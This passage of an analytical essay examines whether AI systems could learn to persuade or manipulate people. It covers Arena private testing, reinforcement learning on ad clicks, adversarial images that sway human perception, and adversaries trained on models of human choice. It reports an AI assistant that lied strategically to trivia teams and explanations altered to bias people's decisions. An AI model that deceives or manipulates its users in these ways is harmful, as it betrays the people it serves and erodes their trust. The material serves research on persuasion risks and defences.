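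Campaigns seem to learn things from testing that they could not easily learn from theory. An ad's tone, messenger and emotional appeal explained very little of the variation in how persuasive ads were, and features associated with stronger effects in 2018 were not associated with them in 2020. Swayable reports that the top 10% of the ads it tested could persuade regardless of topic. But Swayable sells these tests, and some ads in the top 10% will have scored well only because the measurements are noisy.

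### Chatbot Arena's voters

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a clearer case of querying a population. By June 2026, its visitors had cast more than 10 million votes between pairs of anonymous models (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Arena is well known for its public ranking, but companies can also enter unreleased models under made-up names and see how voters respond.

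In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) looked for these private entries among battles they had collected from January to March 2025. They counted 10 from Google and 27 from Meta before its Llama 4 release, with Meta's total rising to 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for models that process images. A company that tests many variants and releases the one with the highest score is doing best-of-n selection with real people as the judges.

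The winner's curse applies here too, so the top score is partly luck. To measure luck alone, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059.

These gaps are small. On the Elo scale, a model with a 17-point lead wins about 52% of votes against the other model, and one with a 38-point lead wins about 55%. A model's win rate over 1,000 votes has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or 22 Elo points, so two identical models could easily end up 17 points apart. Reliably detecting a true 17-point difference would take roughly 6,600 votes per model. The 38-point gap is also inconclusive, because the two versions' error ranges slightly overlap.

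In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of that paper's analysis. Singh and colleagues had simulated the benefit of private testing and reported gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that these gains depend entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen those differences arbitrarily. It estimated that selection inflates a score by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the inflation disappears as new votes come in. That estimate is plausible, since sampling error alone would produce about 14 points if the 50 variants were identical.

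This inflation is the main issue for the leaderboard's fairness, but a persuader would care about the real improvement that remains without it. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The winner should then be about 35 points better than a typical variant, and new voters would prefer it to that variant about 55% of the time. LMArena agrees that private testing helps companies find the models that voters like best. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, its operators called it a positive thing if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, which is true to the extent that voters prefer answers because the answers are better.

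Companies learn from these tests which variant to release, and they also receive the prompts that people type. Singh and colleagues found that entering three variants instead of one raised the share of Arena's prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. When they trained a model on a mix containing 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show that human voters would have been equally impressed.

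As of April 2026, the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets every developer privately test multiple unreleased variants. Arena normally collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant and shares the results and conversation data with the developer. It labels a released model's score preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive, which addresses the score inflation, but developers can still learn from the private tests. Companies evidently want this kind of information. Constantin reports that a paid service offering them detailed analyses of users' judgments reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

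### Advertising clicks as queries

Meta has gone further by using people's responses to train the system that writes the messages. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, started from past ads that advertisers had run in several versions with the same picture and target audience but different text. They compared the versions in pairs and counted the text with more clicks per view as preferred. They then fitted a reward model to these pairs and trained a language model against it, with a penalty for length because the language model otherwise wrote ads that were too long.

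Some advertisers then got the trained model, while others got a version trained only to imitate good ads. The test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and covered about 35,000 advertisers and 640,000 ad texts. Advertisers with the trained model got 6.7% more clicks per view than the others. They could ignore or edit the suggestions, so this figure measures the benefit of offering them the model, which is probably smaller than the benefit of using its text every time.

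Each Facebook user contributed almost nothing to this result, only a record of whether she clicked on an ad. But thousands of people saw each text, and the developers could use the reward model trained on their combined responses to estimate how people would respond to a text without showing anyone another ad. Jiang and colleagues also found that a model trained to rank pairs of texts was better at telling similar texts apart than one trained to predict click rates directly. Comparing two versions of the same ad removes much of the noise from differences in product, picture and audience.

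The researchers would have preferred to train on purchases, which matter more to advertisers than clicks, but purchases are so rare that the signal was too noisy. If 1% of viewers click and 1% of those who click buy something, detecting a 6.7% improvement in clicks would take about 360,000 views of each text, compared with about 36 million for the same improvement in purchases. Persuaders that can test arguments on people will tend to optimise whatever response is quick and common, even if their goal is something slower, such as a lasting change of belief.

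### Do defences against queries work for people?

Defenders of a classifier can hinder query attacks mainly by detecting the attack from its pattern of queries or by making the classifier's answers less informative.

These attacks can be detected because the attacker has to send many nearly identical images. Li and colleagues built a system that reduces each image to a short fingerprint and rejects any image whose fingerprint closely matches an earlier one. Most of the attacks they tried needed thousands of queries, and the system usually caught them within two to six. Switching accounts didn't help the attacker, because the system compared images regardless of who had sent them. Attacks that continued after detection never succeeded.

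A person who remembers earlier messages has a version of this defence, but it fails if the persuader spreads its variations over 500 people, so that each sees only one ordinary-looking argument. Only the platform that delivers the messages could notice the pattern, and it would have trouble distinguishing an attack from normal business. Li and colleagues could treat similarity as suspicious because innocent users rarely submit near-copies of an image, but honest advertisers routinely test near-copies of their ads, and Meta's tool lets them run up to five at once. A language model can also reword an argument so that it shares very little wording with the previous version.

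The other approach, used by Dashtbani and colleagues, is to multiply the classifier's raw scores by a new random factor at each query before converting them into confidences. The top label stays the same, but its reported confidence might be 70% on one query and 95% on the next, so an attacker can't easily tell whether its last change helped. The attacker can average over repeated queries, but the attack then takes more queries.

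A different defence distorts the scores in a fixed way, so that the attacker's real progress sometimes looks like a setback. Fu and colleagues defeated it with an attacker that reverses direction whenever it stops making progress, which reduced the defended classifier's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%. Their own defence breaks the distortion into many short pieces, so the attacker can't tell which direction is right. None of these defences protects against attacks that use only the label, because they leave it unchanged.

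People can make their answers noisier by hiding their reactions. If the standard deviation of answers doubles, a persuader needs four times as many people. The table above shows the same fourfold increase when a yes-or-no answer replaces a 0–100 rating. That increase would stop a small persuader, but a platform with millions of users can average over more of them, much as an attacker averages over repeated queries. Noise also makes it harder for researchers to measure whether a chatbot misleads its users.

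Hiding the decision itself from the persuader is more effective, and the secret ballot is the oldest example. A campaign never learns how any individual voted, so it has to optimise for what people say in surveys. This weakens the persuader to the extent that survey answers differ from votes. Most platforms instead record every click, rating and purchase, because their business depends on it.

Delaying feedback would hurt some strategies much more than others. A search of 100 steps, each building on the last result, would take nearly two years if results came back once a week. Choosing the best of 12 finished arguments takes a single round, so the delay would be only a week. Limiting the number of entries would be a better defence against selection. Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish the score of every variant and suggest a maximum of three private variants per company at a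 time. With equally accurate tests, choosing the best of 3 gains only about 42% as much as choosing the best of 27. The limit would have to cover a whole development period, though, or a company could test nine batches of three.

### What pooling depends on

All of these strategies treat people as interchangeable. A persuader that tests an argument on 1,000 readers learns the argument's average effect on similar readers, which helps with the next reader only if she responds roughly as they did.

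Suppose argument A raises agreement by 10 points among half of readers and has no effect on the rest, while argument B raises it by 10 points among only the other half. Both have an average effect of 5 points. A test that pooled all readers would show no difference between them however many people took part, and the persuader would gain nothing by choosing one over the other. If it could tell the two kinds of reader apart, it could give each reader the argument that works on them and double the average effect to 10 points.

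To find that out from queries, the persuader would have to guess which characteristic divides the readers and then run a separate comparison within each group. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 9,800 people per message in every group, so ten groups need ten times as many people. With 100 possible characteristics to check, even a large platform would have to choose carefully which ones to test, and some apparent differences would be due to chance. In the extreme case where every person responds differently, pooled answers don't show which argument would work on a particular person, so the persuader can learn only from the few queries that person will tolerate.

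Pooled answers also go out of date. An ad that worked before an opponent's attack may not work after it. A persuader with continuous access to people can keep testing and replace outdated results, while one that bought a single large dataset has a model of people as they were when they answered.

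## Do attacks designed on a model of people work on people?

Attacks designed on a model of people can work on people, although people are usually harder to fool than the model, and success depends heavily on which model the attacker uses. Researchers have tested this most carefully with pictures, because they can measure exactly how much an attack changes a picture and then show the same picture to people and to neural networks. Others have used models fitted to human behaviour to design attacks on people's choices in simple games and on decisions they make with advice from an AI system.

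### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues designed their attacks against ten image networks at once. They added a layer to the networks that blurs a picture away from its centre, as the eye does, so that the attacks could not depend on details people would not see. They then altered photographs of cats until the networks labelled them dogs, and vice versa, and did the same with spiders and snakes and with broccoli and cabbage. They changed each colour value by at most 32 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A change of that size is visible, but someone with time to look would still call an altered cat a cat.

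Thirty-eight people took part. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns that cut off further processing, and the viewer then chose between two labels. For comparison, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding them to the picture. Flipped perturbations are just as strong but no longer line up with the picture. They almost never fooled two networks that the researchers hadn't used to design the perturbations, while upright ones fooled those networks 57% to 89% of the time.

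People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbations in 61 of 91 cases, where each case is one participant's work on one pair of labels.

In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog". They chose the attack's target label more often than chance for all three pairs of labels, so the alterations did more than make the pictures harder to recognise. But this preference was statistically significant only in their faster answers.

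Typical pictures from the experiment did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two explanations. The brain, given time, uses feedback connections that their networks lacked, and this may make people harder to fool. Or people with time may still be vulnerable, but to attacks that such networks can't find. In that case, a better model of human vision would help an attacker.

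### Smaller changes, no time limit

Some of the same researchers later devised a more sensitive test, reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). They took a single photograph, for example of an omelette, and made two versions of it, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People saw both versions side by side for as long as they wanted. In some blocks of trials they were asked to pick the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. Both versions still looked like an omelette, so the obvious content didn't help people choose. Their answers followed the question, and general damage to one picture could not explain this because both questions used the same pair.

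When no colour value changed by more than 2 steps, people picked the version that the attack favoured on 52% of trials. A network that the attackers had not used to design the images picked it on 85.3%. Chance is 50%, so the bias was 2 percentage points for people and about 35 for the network. An experimenter needs roughly 4,900 independent choices to detect a 2-point bias reliably, so a bias that small matters only to an attacker who reaches a great many people. People's bias grew with larger changes and averaged about 6 points across all four sizes, the largest of which was 16 steps.

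Some pictures worked on people much better than others, and a held-out network could weakly predict which ones. In three versions of the experiment, the network's bias on each picture correlated with people's bias at 0.13, 0.18 and 0.29. By the earlier selection formula, an attacker who used that network to choose the best of 12 finished pictures would gain 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. Noise in people's answers lowers these correlations, so they probably understate the network's usefulness.

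Veerabadran and colleagues also compared two surrogates that classified photographs almost equally well (86.3% and 86.6% accuracy). One was a convolutional network, which builds up a picture from small neighbouring patches. The other used self-attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other directly. When people were asked which of two attacked pictures looked more like the target, they reliably chose the one from the self-attention network, a preference an attacker could not have predicted from the accuracy figures. The self-attention network's perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, and, like people, it relied somewhat more on shape than the convolutional network did.

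### Networks trained to resist attack

In adversarial training, developers attack an image network while training it and teach it to give the original label anyway. This makes the network less sensitive to tiny changes that people ignore. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, asked whether these "robustified" networks are also better surrogates for people. Earlier studies gave some reason to expect this, because they had found that activity inside robustified networks resembled activity in the visual areas of primate brains more closely than activity inside ordinary networks did.

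The experiment used four versions of one network, an ordinary one and three trained against attacks of increasing strength. Each version generated perturbations for photographs of nine kinds of animal, without data from human viewers. On Amazon's crowdworking site, 119 people then saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and chose among nine labels: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

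Gaziv and colleagues measured a perturbation by its length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Their main results are for a length of 30, which is equivalent to changing every value by about 20 steps on the 0–255 scale. This is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. Random noise of that length does not change people's answers.

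Perturbations from the ordinary network had only a weak effect on people and didn't steer them toward a chosen animal. With perturbations from the best robustified network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When that network's perturbations targeted a particular animal, people reported that animal about 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Both figures include a correction for careless answers.

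The 60% is the more informative result, because destroying the picture would not make most people answer "crab" when that was the attacker's target. The disruption figure alone can't show whether the attack replaced what people saw or merely destroyed it, since a viewer who could make out nothing and guessed among nine labels would also miss the original animal 89% of the time. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit on length, did not work either.

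The attack's success did not depend much on the starting picture. The success rate was 55% for arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media and 70% for pure noise, although the noise-based pictures of some animals were often unconvincing.

The best surrogate was trained against perturbations of length 3. Training against length 1 gave a clearly worse surrogate, and training against length 10 gave a slightly less efficient one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in attacks from one network on another, where a little robust training helped but a lot hurt.

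Gaziv and colleagues also tried the attacks on a second network of the same type, trained separately. The perturbation had to be about twice as large for people as for this network to cause the same disruption. If a perturbation's effect is proportional to its size, one designed on the surrogate had about half as much effect on people as on the second network. The experiment can't show whether this is because people are less sensitive or because their gradient points in a somewhat different direction.

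Whether these people made mistakes is also debatable. Elsayed and colleagues could say that their viewers were wrong because the same viewers would have answered correctly with more time, but in Gaziv and colleagues' study, viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. A perturbation that gives a dog the markings and outline of a bird may make the picture look more like a bird, even to people with unlimited time. The study shows that a surrogate can steer what people report, which is closer to persuasiveness than to exploitability.

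### The objection that people and networks rarely agree

Before most of these results, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argued in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people and networks agreed only weakly, and that the agreement depended on how experimenters set up the test. They mainly criticized a 2019 study by Zhou and Firestone, which showed people pictures that look like abstract patterns or television static but that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. In one of that study's experiments, people chose among 48 labels for each picture, and around 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

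That figure counted people as agreeing with the network if they matched it on 2 of 48 pictures. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would have met this standard. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of pictures, compared with 2% expected by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them.

They then showed that people's agreement with the network depended heavily on the answer options. The network was more than 99% confident that one picture containing a fluorescent orange curve was a volcano. "Volcano" was a sensible guess if the other labels were random objects, but not if they were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which could also contain an orange curve. Over ten such pictures, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives but only 28.5% with competing ones, where chance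 was 25%. Using other pictures that the network labelled just as confidently could push agreement below chance.

Pictures that fool many networks at once can still fail to fool people. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 pictures that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. Two networks chosen at random agreed on a picture more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternative labels were competitive. People agreed with one another more than with the networks. So averaging these networks would not remove the quirks they share.

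The effect Elsayed and colleagues found in people is real but small. People's accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points, while networks got the same pictures wrong with high confidence.

Later work has mostly supported the objection for ordinary networks. Veerabadran and colleagues' 52% is a very weak effect, and Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks designed on ordinary networks could not steer people at all. But the objection does not apply to robustified networks. Gaziv and colleagues picked their starting photographs at random, pushed each one towards all eight other animals, and offered the same nine labels every time, so their 60% could not have come from choosing convenient pictures or easy alternatives.

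Pictures made from random noise allow an even more direct comparison. Dujmović and colleagues generated some with two ordinary networks and asked people which of three contained a given object. People did no better than chance, either overall or on any single picture. When Gaziv and colleagues made pictures from noise with a robustified network, people chose the intended label 70% of the time. The tasks were not identical, but the choice of network is the most likely reason for such a large difference.

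Resistance to attack is still only a rough sign of a good surrogate. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) states its position in its title, and the poorer results from Gaziv and colleagues' most heavily trained network suggest the same.

### Steering brain activity

A surrogate can improve further if the attacker fits it to the individual target. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, did this with macaques. On one day they showed a monkey ordinary pictures and recorded the responses of about ten sites in its inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Overnight they fitted a network's internal units to those responses, then used the fitted model to design small perturbations for new pictures. Each perturbation was meant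 to raise activity at one chosen site, or in a chosen pattern across several, without affecting the other sites. The next day they showed the monkey the perturbed pictures.

The changes were nearly invisible to people but had large effects. One site fired between 54 and 294 times a second in response to the original pictures, and an average of 514 times a second when the researchers targeted it. The sites they did not target changed little. When they tried to produce patterns across ten sites, activity moved an average of 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, about two and a half times the unintended change.

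The model predicted fairly well which patterns would be easy to produce, but it exaggerated how strongly the brain would respond. An attacker could use such a model to choose among attacks, but would need real measurements to know how well they worked. The model also predicted that no single perturbation would work on every picture, so an attacker would have to design a new one for each picture.

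These experiments measured the activity of neurons, and the monkeys made no judgments about what they saw. For people the evidence is less direct. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) used brain scans of people looking at photographs to examine models of the brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Its results again favour robustified networks over ordinary ones, but nobody yet knows how the real brain areas respond to such small perturbations.

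### Steering choices with rewards

Pictures are unusual because a network can learn to recognise animals without any data on human behaviour. An attacker targeting people's choices, by contrast, has to train a surrogate model on records of what people did.

One standard test is a game in which a player chooses between two options 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. Before each choice, the attacker decides whether each option will carry a reward, with the aim of making the player favour one of them. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option, so it can't simply reward the player for every choice it wants. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition on this kind of problem to find out whether quantitative models of choice influence people more effectively than qualitative principles from psychology.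 The organisers eventually tested the entries on 3,521 people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes an entry that relied on people's liking for regularity. It rewarded the target option in a structured sequence and suspended the sequence when the player strayed.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a machine to find the strategy. They fitted a recurrent neural network to the games of 484 people whom nobody was trying to manipulate. The network keeps a running summary of a player's choices and rewards and predicts the next choice. They then froze this model and trained a second network, the adversary, to play against it. The adversary scored a point whenever the simulated player chose the target option.

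Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on 157 new people. They chose the target option 70% of the time, although both options had the same number of rewards. Simulated players had chosen it 76.4% of the time, so the bias in real people, measured from an even 50% split, was about three-quarters of the predicted size. The researchers think some of the shortfall may come from differences between the two groups of participants.

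The adversary's main strategy was to hide the other option's rewards. It assigned rewards to the target early on, until the player was choosing it regularly, and then assigned rewards to the other option on turns when the player was unlikely to pick it. It could time this well because the fitted model updated its prediction after each of the player's choices.

The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple textbook rule that estimates each option's value and adjusts the estimate after every reward. The table shows how often each adversary's opponents chose the target option, where 50% means no influence.

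| Adversary trained against | Against a Q-learner | Against the model of people | Against real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 73.4% | 58.1% | not tested |
| Model of people | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

If the fitted model is reasonably accurate, an attacker who assumed that people learn by this rule would have produced only about a third of the possible bias. An attack designed for the wrong model of learning still works a little, probably because some tactics, such as giving generous rewards at the start, work on most learners.

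Training against a surrogate also greatly reduced the number of games people had to play. Records of 484 ordinary games were enough to build the surrogate. To choose the final adversary, Dezfouli and colleagues compared 18 settings at nine stages of training, running 2,000 simulated games for each combination. That makes 324,000 games, on top of those needed to train the adversaries, and no attacker could easily recruit people to play that many.

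The target option carried a reward as often as the other, so preferring it was not clearly a mistake. A second task measured errors directly. In 350 rapid trials, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of trials. The adversary could only decide when the rare symbols appeared, and it received no information about how each person was doing. It placed more of them towards the end, when people in the training data had made more errors, but not so close together that people would stay alert. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, an increase of 23%.

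The last task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their model to 232 people who had played against random repayments, then used this same surrogate to train two adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and the other to equalize both sides' earnings. The earnings-maximizing adversary returned a lot at first, repaying up to 75% even when an investment was very small, then cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than random repayments did. The equalizing adversary significantly narrowed the gap in earnings.

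Training an adversary against a model of people can lead to situations where the model predicts their behaviour badly, just as heavy optimisation against a reward model can. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their recurrent networks very small, at most ten units, to reduce this risk. The modest gap between results with simulated and real players suggests that this worked for these games.

People differ in how easily such an attack can steer them. In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 conference paper, George, Iyer and colleagues used even smaller networks, of four units, to analyse attacks in the two-option game and the key-pressing task. They found that an adversary gradually changes the preferences a player keeps returning to, rather than nudging each choice separately. A measure of each person's behaviour before the attack correlated with susceptibility at −0.60, and the 36% who resisted started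 out nearly indifferent between the options. Such a measure could help an attacker with records of people's past choices pick targets, or help a platform's auditors find people who need protection.

### Steering people through AI advice

Two further studies come closer to persuasion, since the attacker influences judgments about facts. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) asked people to make four kinds of yes-or-no decision: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased and whether it was toxic. An AI system recommended an answer and explained it by listing how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had counted for or against it.

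For each task, Li and Yin trained a small network to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. They used data from only 272 people in all, with 15 decisions each, and the networks predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly. Guessing that people would always follow the AI might have done nearly as well. But each explanation was a list of numbers, so the researchers could use the network's gradient to adjust the numbers until the network predicted the decision they wanted, much as an attacker adjusts the pixels of an image. They did not change the AI's recommendations, and the numbers still had to add up to support them.

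In one test, Li and Yin altered explanations to make people's judgments unfair, for example by leading them to judge women as low earners and men as high earners, or Black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to. They compared people who saw these explanations with people who saw explanations from two standard methods. In the income and reoffending tasks, the altered explanations significantly widened the gap in false positives (wrong "yes" answers) between the groups being judged. In the text-bias task, they widened the gap in false negatives. In the toxicity task, the effect on false positives was only marginally significant. When Li and Yin instead altered the explanations to steer people toward the answers most likely to be correct, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

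People rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and trustworthy as the genuine ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong. But most groups had 60 to 90 people, so the study would often have missed a difference in ratings smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, and people may have had mild doubts that it could not detect.

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) compared two surrogates in the same experiment. Teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After answering individually, they saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team's score was the number of points it had given to those who were right. On ten questions, the assistant was correct 75% of the time. On the other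 fifteen, it chose each time whether to lie. When it lied, it sided with the team's most accurate member if that person was wrong.

To plan its lies, the assistant needed to predict how the team's trust would change. For 12 teams it used a hand-built model from psychology, in which trust depends on how often each member has been right and wrong so far. For the other 13 it used a neural network trained on data from earlier play. The network predicted the division of points better than the hand-built model, which did worse than assuming that everyone would get equal shares.

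The attack based on the network lowered teams' scores significantly (p < 0.01). The attack based on the hand-built model also lowered them, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05). This fits the idea that a more accurate surrogate does more harm, but the attacks also differed in other ways. The one using the hand-built model planned to the end of the game and was designed to maximise the damage caused by the assistant's presence, while the one using the network planned five rounds ahead and was designed to minimise the score. All 25 teams faced a planned attack, so the study doesn't measure how much worse planned lies are than random ones.

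Teams learned to distrust the assistant, especially under the more damaging attack. They saw the correct answer after every round, so each lie reduced their trust in the assistant. But they adjusted too slowly to avoid the losses, and they did not get better at recognising their own best and worst members.

### How arguments differ

These experiments show that attacks designed on a fitted surrogate can steer people whose data was not used to fit it. But they all involve inputs much simpler than an argument. In the two-option game, the adversary had only four moves on each turn: reward both options, neither, only the first, or only the second. The surrogate was trained on about 48,000 human choices, so its training data covered most of the situations that normally arise. Li and Yin's explanations for the income task consisted of seven numbers. A picture consists of many more, but small changes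 to it have fairly smooth effects.

A 200-word argument can bring in any fact, example or quotation. To predict its effect, a surrogate would have to account for what the reader already knows, what she would find plausible and which claims she would question. Changing a single word can reverse an argument's meaning, so a model that is accurate for one version may be wrong about the next. Models fitted to a few hundred people could not learn all this from scratch.

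People also have longer to think about arguments. Three minutes is 900 times as long as the 200 milliseconds for which Gaziv and colleagues showed each picture. Elsayed and colleagues' attacks stopped working once people could look properly, and a reader who pauses over a doubtful quotation might recover in the same way. But extra time isn't a complete defence, since Veerabadran and colleagues' viewers had no time limit and still showed a small bias. Time helps most when people can use it to check something, as when a reader returns to the passage and finds the sentence that the argument left out. It would help less in the two-option game, where players have no way to find out where the next reward will be.

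Most of the participants also worked alone and for small payments. Participants in Musaffar and colleagues' study worked in teams, but discussion did not keep them from being misled, perhaps because the assistant always lied in support of a respected teammate. The teams also could not look up the answers. Someone who asks a better-informed friend or searches for the claim gets evidence that the persuader does not control and that a model of her reactions would not predict.

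Some of the differences favour the persuader. The adversaries worked under strict limits: equal numbers of rewards, a fixed proportion of rare symbols, a maximum change to each picture. Someone writing an argument can use whatever readers will believe. The teams in Musaffar and colleagues' study also found out within minutes that the assistant had lied, but people who accept a false argument about history or economic policy may never find out. The persuader can then keep their trust and use it again.

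## How much do systems trained on approval data know about human judgment?

Systems trained on approval data can predict fairly well which of two ordinary answers people will prefer. They do much worse when the answers are unusual or when predicting a particular person's preference. There is little direct evidence on whether they can predict what people will come to believe. A reward model and the chatbot trained against it may also learn different things about human judgment, because the chatbot learns only from the reward model's scores.

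### The case for a near white-box model

Dezfouli et al. and Li and Yin each fitted their surrogates to data from a few hundred people, but AI companies have far more data. Arena alone has collected millions of votes. Public datasets are much smaller. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four that keep several people's answers to each comparison, with roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons in each. Reward models also start out as language models, so they have learned a great deal from human writing before training on any votes.

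A reward model is a neural network, so anyone who has its parameters can compute how a change of wording would affect its score. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with a public reward model. They started with a row of x's and used the model's gradient to choose which words to swap in, until the score was very high. They also used each of ten reward models to score every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens) as an answer to the same question.

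Training against a reward model is another reason to expect a chatbot to know about human judgment. The chatbot scores higher when it gives answers the evaluator rewards, so training favours anything in the chatbot that helps it predict what the evaluator will reward.

### What a comparison leaves out

Nearly all of this knowledge has to come from comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into scores. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the sum of −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to each choice people made. A choice given a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to this sum and one given 10% adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes increase it the most.

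The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 points to every score would change none of the predictions. The scores can therefore show whether one argument is more convincing than another, but not whether either is convincing.

The formula also doesn't account for who made each choice. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other. A reward model fitted to those votes scores the first answer 0.04 points higher. It would give the same scores if everyone were almost indifferent and chose nearly at random. If people had firm but opposite preferences, a persuader who knew each person's preference could please all of them, while one who knew only the average could please 51%. If everyone were almost indifferent, knowing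 each person's preference wouldn't help.

The formula also doesn't record how long people looked, so a vote cast after two seconds counts as much as one cast after an hour of checking. If most votes are quick, the reward model mainly learns what people like at a glance. That would help a persuader more with the reader who has three minutes than with a careful reader who has an afternoon.

Approval data also record only which reply a person chose, not why she chose it. Oprea and Bâra point out that she may have weighed helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity. When they gave their models separate measurements of each reply's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal, the best score rose to 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing. The models had apparently missed some fairly simple patterns when they had only the text.

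### Four tests

A reward model would come close to white-box access if it could predict

- which of two ordinary answers people will prefer,
- how people will react to unusual answers, especially ones found by optimising against the reward model,
- how one particular person will respond, and
- what people will believe afterwards, as well as what they will approve of.

Most published accuracy figures measure how well systems predict people's judgments of ordinary answers. A persuader depends more on three other abilities. It searches for unusual arguments, so it needs to predict how people will judge those. It often faces one person at a time, so it needs to predict how that particular person will respond. It usually wants to change a belief, so it needs to predict what will change the person's mind, as well as what they will approve of.

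### Ordinary answers

*DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models, one proprietary and one public, on pairs of answers for which people had picked a clear winner. The table shows how often each model picked the same winner, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
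| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

The smallest gap, on miscellaneous prompts, could be due to chance, but the others are large. Academic researchers mostly study public reward models, so their results may understate what companies have.

No model could predict every vote, because people disagree. In *TASTE* (2026), five people judged pairs of AI-generated graphic designs, and on average one person's choice matched the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked research reports, a task closer to judging arguments. They agreed 63% of the time when they worked independently and about 85% after they discussed their disagreements. The tasks and measures differ, but the proprietary model's 72% to 88% seems to fall in the same range as agreement between people.

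A reward model trained on people's separate first impressions learns to predict those impressions, but these annotators often changed their rankings after hearing what others had noticed. A persuader that uses such a model as a surrogate for human judgment may therefore predict less accurately how a reader will respond after talking an argument over with friends.

If the accuracy on generic prompts carried over to drafts of an argument, a persuader could benefit a lot. By the earlier formula, the proprietary model's 74% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, and the public model's 60% to about 0.3. Choosing the draft the model rates highest out of 12 would then gain about 1.1 standard deviations with the proprietary model and 0.5 with the public one.

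The real gain would probably be smaller. *DualEval* left out ties, which are the hardest pairs to predict. Two drafts of the same argument by the same writer are also likely to be more alike than two chatbots' answers to a question. People tend to disagree about the subjects on which persuaders are most active, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models' ratings of answers to open-ended questions matched human ratings much less closely when the human raters disagreed.

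### Unusual and optimised answers

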